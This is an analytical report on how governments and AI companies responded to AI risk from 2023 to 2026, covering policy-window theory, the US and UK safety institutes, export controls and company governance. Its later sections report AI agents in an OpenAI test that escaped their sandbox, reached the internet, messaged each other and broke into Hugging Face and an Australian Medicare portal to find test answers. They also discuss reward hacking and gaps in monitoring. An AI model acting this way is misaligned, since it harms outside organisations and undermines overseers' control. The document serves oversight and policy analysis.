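Commercial hopes are a better explanation for Europe, because ministers have little to gain from talking about extinction while they are courting investors. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Britain had published a plan for AI-led growth the month before.

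Some officials may also have begun to doubt the warnings. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, then released it without a disaster. Almost two years had passed since the open letters of 2023, and most people's worst experience of AI was a chatbot that made things up. It was reasonable to become more sceptical of people who had predicted trouble soon, but most of the warnings were about models more capable than any that existed in 2023, so two quiet years were weak evidence against them.

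### Advice for an unreceptive government

Whittlestone suggests three ways specialists can work while governments aren't interested. One is to try to raise interest by giving decision-makers or the public better arguments. This assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which she thinks is reasonable up to a point.

Specialists can also accept the current level of official interest in AI safety and propose measures that reduce AI risk while serving another goal. For example, a government that wants growth may pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. A government that cares about national security may pay for testing, and almost any government wants to be ready for a cyberattack on its power stations. Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be genuine, since specialists who disguise a safety policy as something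 else damage their own credibility.

Or they can prepare for interest to return. She thought an AI incident or a startling new ability might revive it within months, and she advised people to draft regulations that had no chance of passing at the time. Interest took somewhat longer to return than she suggested, but she was right about the cause.

Her last piece of advice resembles an older theory of why governments act when they do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three things have to come together:

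- a problem that officials recognise, often because of a crisis or a change in some statistic
- a workable proposal, which specialists have usually been refining for years
- political will, which depends on elections, the public mood and who holds office.

Each develops mostly for its own reasons. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal can attach it to the current problem. Windows can open on a schedule, as with a yearly budget, or without warning. They tend to close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem or because something else happens.

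This theory is easy to misuse, since after any law passes one can look back and find a window. It is informative only if it predicts that little will happen while one of the three is missing. The events of 2026 allow a rough test.

### Mythos, and a shutdown without a plan

In March 2026 the White House published a national framework for AI. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), the administration used it to urge Congress to override state AI laws, shield developers from liability and avoid creating a new regulator.

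Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the following month. It did not release the model publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Officials in Washington now recognised the problem, but the administration had just argued against the most obvious kind of proposal for addressing it.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, although Kingdon's theory would predict inaction. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and its head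 had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, but the test results seem to have made little difference. The chief of staff and the treasury secretary later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

Kingdon's theory still holds in a modified form. It mostly explains how new policies get onto the agenda, but a president's staff can act without a new policy if an existing law gives them the power. Export controls were available, so officials used them, though they were a blunt tool, as Rasser's title implies. If a procedure had already existed for ordering a developer to fix a particular weakness, or to limit who could use a model's hacking abilities, the administration might not have had to choose between ignoring Mythos and shutting it down.

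Congress had made more progress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved a bill on 25 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

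Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had earlier drafted a much larger bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent auditors. The bill stalled because most Democrats disliked a provision that would override state laws. Transformer reports that committee members then tried to add more money to the smaller bill, but a House rule stopped them. The rule forbids a bill from exceeding the ceiling that the appropriations committee has set for an agency, which was $20 million for CAISI.

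### An accord, a task force and another new name

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer, which gave Washington a more alarming problem than a model its developer had withheld. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Yet *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) found almost no substantive response from Washington in mid-September. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year.

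By then there were many proposals, but they lacked the president's support. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the administration had refused in August to publish its own long-awaited framework on access to frontier models. When a reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said that he had none and that his worry was losing to China.

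The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Such a briefing can make ambassadors aware of a danger, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. In Kingdon's terms, the Council had heard about the problem but had no proposal that both countries were likely to accept.

Washington's main response came six days later, when leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covered internal tests of their models, independent audits and oversight by their boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Shevlane and colleagues had called for outside audits 40 months earlier, and the idea had now reached a president, though it was still not law. By early November the administration had not said how it would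 check that the companies were keeping their commitments.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though they needn't amend old contracts or regulations, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so the order may make official documents harder to understand.

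CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about 16 months. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came with changes to who was in charge. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

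Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. The force may consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government when someone hacks them or their systems try to get around safeguards. California's law already requires developers to report some critical incidents to the state.

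Democrats objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules. A task force can still be useful if it prepares a proposal for the next policy window, but 120 days is about how long AI models' time horizons take to double at the faster rate. It can also be a way to postpone a decision. The report is due in early 2027, and a recommendation for a legal reporting duty would suggest that the task force did more than delay.

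### Britain from Mythos to the attack on a ministry

The British government learned about Mythos much faster. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Security experts cited them widely. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network in much less than the 20 or so hours a skilled person would need.

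This knowledge had little visible effect on Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI had at first seemed a largely peripheral issue for him. But his adviser on AI, Jade Leung, was also AISI's chief technology officer, and she had advised his predecessor too.

In September the government appointed Leung security adviser to its AI Taskforce and vice-chair of AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that she was giving up both of her full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. The government had yet to choose a new adviser. It would still have Leung's advice, but much less of her time, as interest in AI safety was rising.

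Burnham had meanwhile given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 12 October, Narayan compared AI to the textile mills of the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect the children who worked in the mills, but these achieved little until 1833, when the government hired four inspectors to enforce them. Narayan has nearly the opposite problem, because AISI has more than a hundred specialists but no law for them to enforce.

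He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained to ITPro that the plans had no timetable, and that a duty to report incidents might apply only to victims of an attack, such as hospitals, and not to AI companies.

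The plans were more definite on cybersecurity, where the government already had a routine. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that officials had used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, then fixed them. A monitoring service had helped cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. New rules were to come mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. This approach is close to Whittlestone's second path, since a minister can support the bill without any opinion on superintelligence.

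In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. At about the same time he received a letter from AISI's directors, which the institute published on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

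Inc. Russia's summary of the letter lists some of the figures behind this warning. In August, Anthropic's models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from half a workday at the start of the year. Companies use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what AI can do. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

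Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His government's Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, though 10 Downing Street doesn't say how much of this AISI will get. The government also promised to amend the cyber bill to require a review of whether the bill should cover government services, including the ministry that attackers had just disabled.

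Burnham proposed an international agreement on frontier models themselves. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would disclose risks and independent experts could check how the developers manage them. The G20 presidency is one of Kingdon's scheduled windows, so a country can prepare for it. But the leaders won't meet until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long. AISI is drafting standards in the meantime, but they are voluntary.

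All three of Kingdon's conditions seem to have been present for cybersecurity, and the government acted. For duties on AI developers, Britain had a recognised problem and a prime minister who said he cared, but the government had published no bill of its own and had rejected the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI's supporters proposed.

### Did specialists inside government shorten the response?

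If expertise inside government speeds up its response, Britain should have responded faster than the United States, because AISI had far more money and people than CAISI. The exact comparison depends on what one counts. CAISI's 2026 budget is usually given as $10 million, but Transformer adds $5 million, half of a loan that CAISI can spend over two years.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
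| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Leadership, late 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Publication of test results | Many, though it shares some privately | None since the administration stopped it in June |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

AISI shortened the early stages of uptake. It had access to Mythos, tested the model and published its findings within a week. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but outsiders can't learn from those.

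It is much less clear that AISI shortened the later stages. About seven months passed between its findings on Mythos and Burnham's decision to take charge, more than four of them after he became prime minister. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thinks it reflects poorly on Burnham that he needed an attack on a ministry and a letter from AISI before he took the subject seriously. The attack and the letter came so close together that nobody can tell which moved him more. Without an institute, a prime minister might have treated the attack as an ordinary IT failure, and would have had to rely on the companies to explain what was happening inside them.

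The United States took its most drastic step within about two months of the Mythos announcement, when it shut down two leading models without involving its specialists. It reversed the decision less than three weeks later. A government can therefore act quickly without specialists, but its decisions may be harder to justify and easier to undo, because nobody has to explain which test result would lead to a shutdown or what a developer must do to end one.

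Comparing two countries can't settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. American companies make most of the leading models, so an American president has more to lose from restricting them and more power to do so. AISI also depends on American permission to make full use of its expertise. While the Trump administration was keeping new models from foreign testers in 2026, AISI's staff of over a hundred was of limited use for the models that mattered most.

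### The argument that Washington is losing its capacity

On 29 October 2026, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* argued that any collective effort on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately.

The year's events at CAISI support the argument. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Other staff had also left.

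Money would not have prevented most of this. CAISI employed Paul Christiano and other well-regarded researchers, and it tested Mythos before the shutdown, so the government had the expertise and didn't use it. No law requires officials to consult CAISI or companies to listen to it. Its British counterpart also lacks this legal standing, but its staff work closely with the intelligence services and the National Cyber Security Centre, and for over a year one of its leaders was also the prime minister's adviser.

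On that reasoning, moving senior CAISI officials to the White House could be an improvement. One White House official told the news site The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Supporters argue that it might bring the center more attention and perhaps more funding, according to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

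The ban on publishing makes the critics' fear more plausible. If CAISI still published its results, Congress and outside researchers could compare them with the White House's claims. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. Without the reports, members who want to act have to rely on the companies, AISI or leaks.

### Preparing for the next window

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the next opportunity to come from Congress. He presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he is an advocate. By his count, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing.

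Even so, an AI bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need four Republican senators to pass a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11, plus up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks passing a bill is probably achievable, since several Republican senators have led efforts on AI. He doubts that a strong bill could get enough votes to override a veto without another shock at least as big as the summer's incidents.

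He therefore wants specialists to draft good legislation now, much as Whittlestone did when nobody was interested. He expects the debate after a serious disaster to be angrier, to involve many legislators who know little about AI, and to settle on a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Legislators may have only days or weeks to decide. The export controls on Mythos are a mild example of what officials do under such pressure when they have nothing better prepared.

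Congress can take some steps without a shock. It can hold hearings and question company staff under oath about unpublished test results. It can also attach money for CAISI to one of the annual bills that fund the government, which a president can't easily veto.

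## What company leaders do with their own safety findings, 2023 to 2026

Congress might need to question company staff under oath because staff usually learn of a danger before any official does. But the people who ran the test also have to get their finding to someone in the company who can delay a release or stop a training run. The finding may never reach that person, or that person may decide to keep the launch date anyway.

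### Who can delay a model

OpenAI's safety staff test each new model and compare the results with thresholds the company set in advance. OpenAI defines two thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with High capability could make known kinds of severe harm easier to cause, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could make new kinds of severe harm possible, so it also needs safeguards during development.

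The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that recommends whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or someone he appoints makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them and has had the power to delay a release since September 2024.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe a similar process. One team tests for dangerous capabilities, another looks for weaknesses in its conclusions, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Claude Opus 4 got its stricter safeguards through this process in 2025.

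At both companies, executives make the decisions with advice from safety staff, and the board depends on what it hears from them. The routes that safety findings take also lead mainly to a decision about whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with European and Californian law, rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high, but covers only some of the risks from models that OpenAI uses internally. A research model that nobody plans to sell may never come up for a release decision, however dangerous it is to train or test.

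### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was a dispute over safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast that May that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported an example in the Wall Street Journal. In late 2022, Altman told the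 board that a safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

Both accounts could be right. Toner complained that the board couldn't rely on the information it was given, and she didn't claim that the directors had a test result showing a dangerous model. But a board can't act on safety findings if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about them. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, so staff had little reason to side with them. Although the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, the employees and Microsoft could undo the decision within a week.

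### The safety team leaves

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told reporters that the team never received the promised share.

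Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. He and Brockman argued that nobody had a proven method for getting to AGI safely, and that the company had to learn partly by releasing systems and watching how people used them. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle how much computing power the team got. If the former staff are right, the company acknowledged the problem and hired people to work on it, then failed to give them what they needed.

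That same month it emerged that departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known, and the company dropped the terms. Such terms matter because former employees are among the few people who can disclose a finding when leaders ignore it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public. California's SB 53 later granted part of this request. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, but it doesn't cover disclosures to the public.

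### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's main reason was that a careful developer who pauses alone may only leave AI development to careless ones. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments hadn't turned such policies into rules for everyone, as it had hoped. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work.

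The argument is coherent, but it is close to the one OpenAI's founders used to justify trying to build AGI before Google did. It would also excuse almost any company in a close race, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In Anthropic's defence, a promise its leaders no longer intended to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Anthropic's leaders still paused some work after dropping the promise. Six months later, on 31 August, the company announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then, its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The old policy would have made such a pause harder to avoid.

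### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents taking the test were not supposed to reach the internet or, in most cases, communicate with each other. They did both, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

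Staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the agents' message board. They decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let testing resume. Those leading the response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance.

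Each group saw part of the problem and treated it as a smaller one. Uptake failed at its first stage because word of the finding did not pass between teams in the same company. Nobody seems to have suppressed anything, and there is no sign that a chief executive overruled his safety team.

On 27 June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

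Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their report can't confirm what staff knew in May and June. The admissions reflect badly on OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe, but it may have left out others.

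### What made OpenAI stop

On 18 August, 38 days after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for successful results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

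The second reason was a research finding, and OpenAI's own framework required it to act on such a finding before release. But the dates suggest that the attack mattered more. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the attack and reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. If the two-week pause had ended when OpenAI announced it, as the wording implies, the pause began by 4 August, before that conclusion.

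Outside pressure is harder to rule out as a cause of the pause. The public had known of OpenAI's role since 21 July, and a letter from AI company employees dates from that month. Alabama's attorney general didn't send a subpoena until the week of 24 August, so it can't have caused the pause, but executives could have expected something like it.

The September pause is a better comparison. A research model again reached the internet without permission, but this time monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.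 OpenAI had not paused any work after a similar discovery in late May. The attack in between led the company to add a new alarm system and showed its leaders what could happen if they ignored it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety research can change company leaders' decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. The model is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, so a test result, rather than such harm, seems to have delayed a product that would have earned money.

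OpenAI's decision is close to the evidence that would show whether leaders mean what they say about safety, but OpenAI could expect credit for it, and another break-in would have harmed the company far more in October than in June. The finding may have been decisive only because the earlier incident had made it riskier to ignore findings.

### From the company to the government, in days

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and tests for similar behaviour. It found that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

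The table compares the two cases and gives the days since each break-in. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. That break-in happened on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Affected organisation learns of the break-in | By 16 July (5 days), through its own monitoring | 11 September (84 days), from an email |
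| OpenAI knows its agents were responsible | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | Late September (about 14 weeks) |
| Detailed account or records published | 26 August (46 days) | 23 November (157 days) |

The Hugging Face incident came to light faster mainly because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, and had contained and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In Australia, nobody had noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI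 grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) break down the Australian delay. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for up to 54 days, then knew for at least another 29 without telling the government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived, which was 92 days after the break-in.

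More than half of the 92 days therefore passed before anyone at OpenAI found the problem, nearly a third between that discovery and the company giving notice, and a tenth inside the Australian government. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his apology: "Our response here was not good enough."

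Services Australia could have started checking too if it had been told earlier, and it confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. A sender can have good reason to check first, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Because the email went to a public inbox, Australia's AI specialists were among the last to hear.

### What the law required

Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the breach as an AI incident, but the government is now considering a law that would. Developers have reporting duties in Europe and California, but it is unclear whether those duties covered either case.

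The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote the definition for systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added general-purpose models to the Act. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so hacking a company's servers may not count as harm to property.

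The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company never put on the market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a software package registry. It hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach.

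California's SB 53 is narrower still. It requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Loss of control of a model and theft of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. A third kind requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges whether it does. The Hugging Face attack could fall outside all four.

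Reporting deadlines alone would have removed only part of the delay. The European Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved, and SB 53 gives 15 days for most incidents. If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and the report had gone to Australia, the government would have heard 24 days earlier under the Code or 14 days earlier under SB 53. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. Both deadlines run from when the company finds out, so a company that looks less carefully can report less.

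LawAI therefore recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also wants them to report near misses and observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model, even if no harm follows. Under such a rule, the agents' unapproved internet access in late May might have led to a report six weeks before the attack. But officials would have many more reports to read.

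### Would known methods have been enough?

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus in July, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, including staff of the main AI companies. The Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. It came out of a meeting in May, so these conclusions can't be about Hugging Face.

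OpenAI's account still partly supports the claim. The company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. When it replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted staff at a point more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, and found that attempts to compromise its systems could fall to less than a hundredth of the earlier rate.

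These results somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, with that attack in mind. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI had also left out the usual protections to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents used previously unknown software flaws in an environment the company had already tested.

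Monitoring also has gaps. METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

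OpenAI also blames its training. Some runs had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways their designers never intended, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. No existing method reliably prevents this kind of alignment failure, so known methods could probably have cut the attack short but would not have stopped the agents from trying. The Australian delay is a simpler problem, because telling a government about a break-in requires no new research.

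### Letting outsiders in

Bengio and Kankanhalli's group wanted accountability as well as better methods, and the companies have offered some accountability. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord. At about the same time, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control and that the company put growth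 ahead of safety.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. They get some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator with a fixed list of materials is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody asked about.

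Apollo has published some of the terms under which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Under these terms, an evaluator who had heard about the message board from an engineer in late May would have needed OpenAI's confirmation, or other evidence, before telling the public.
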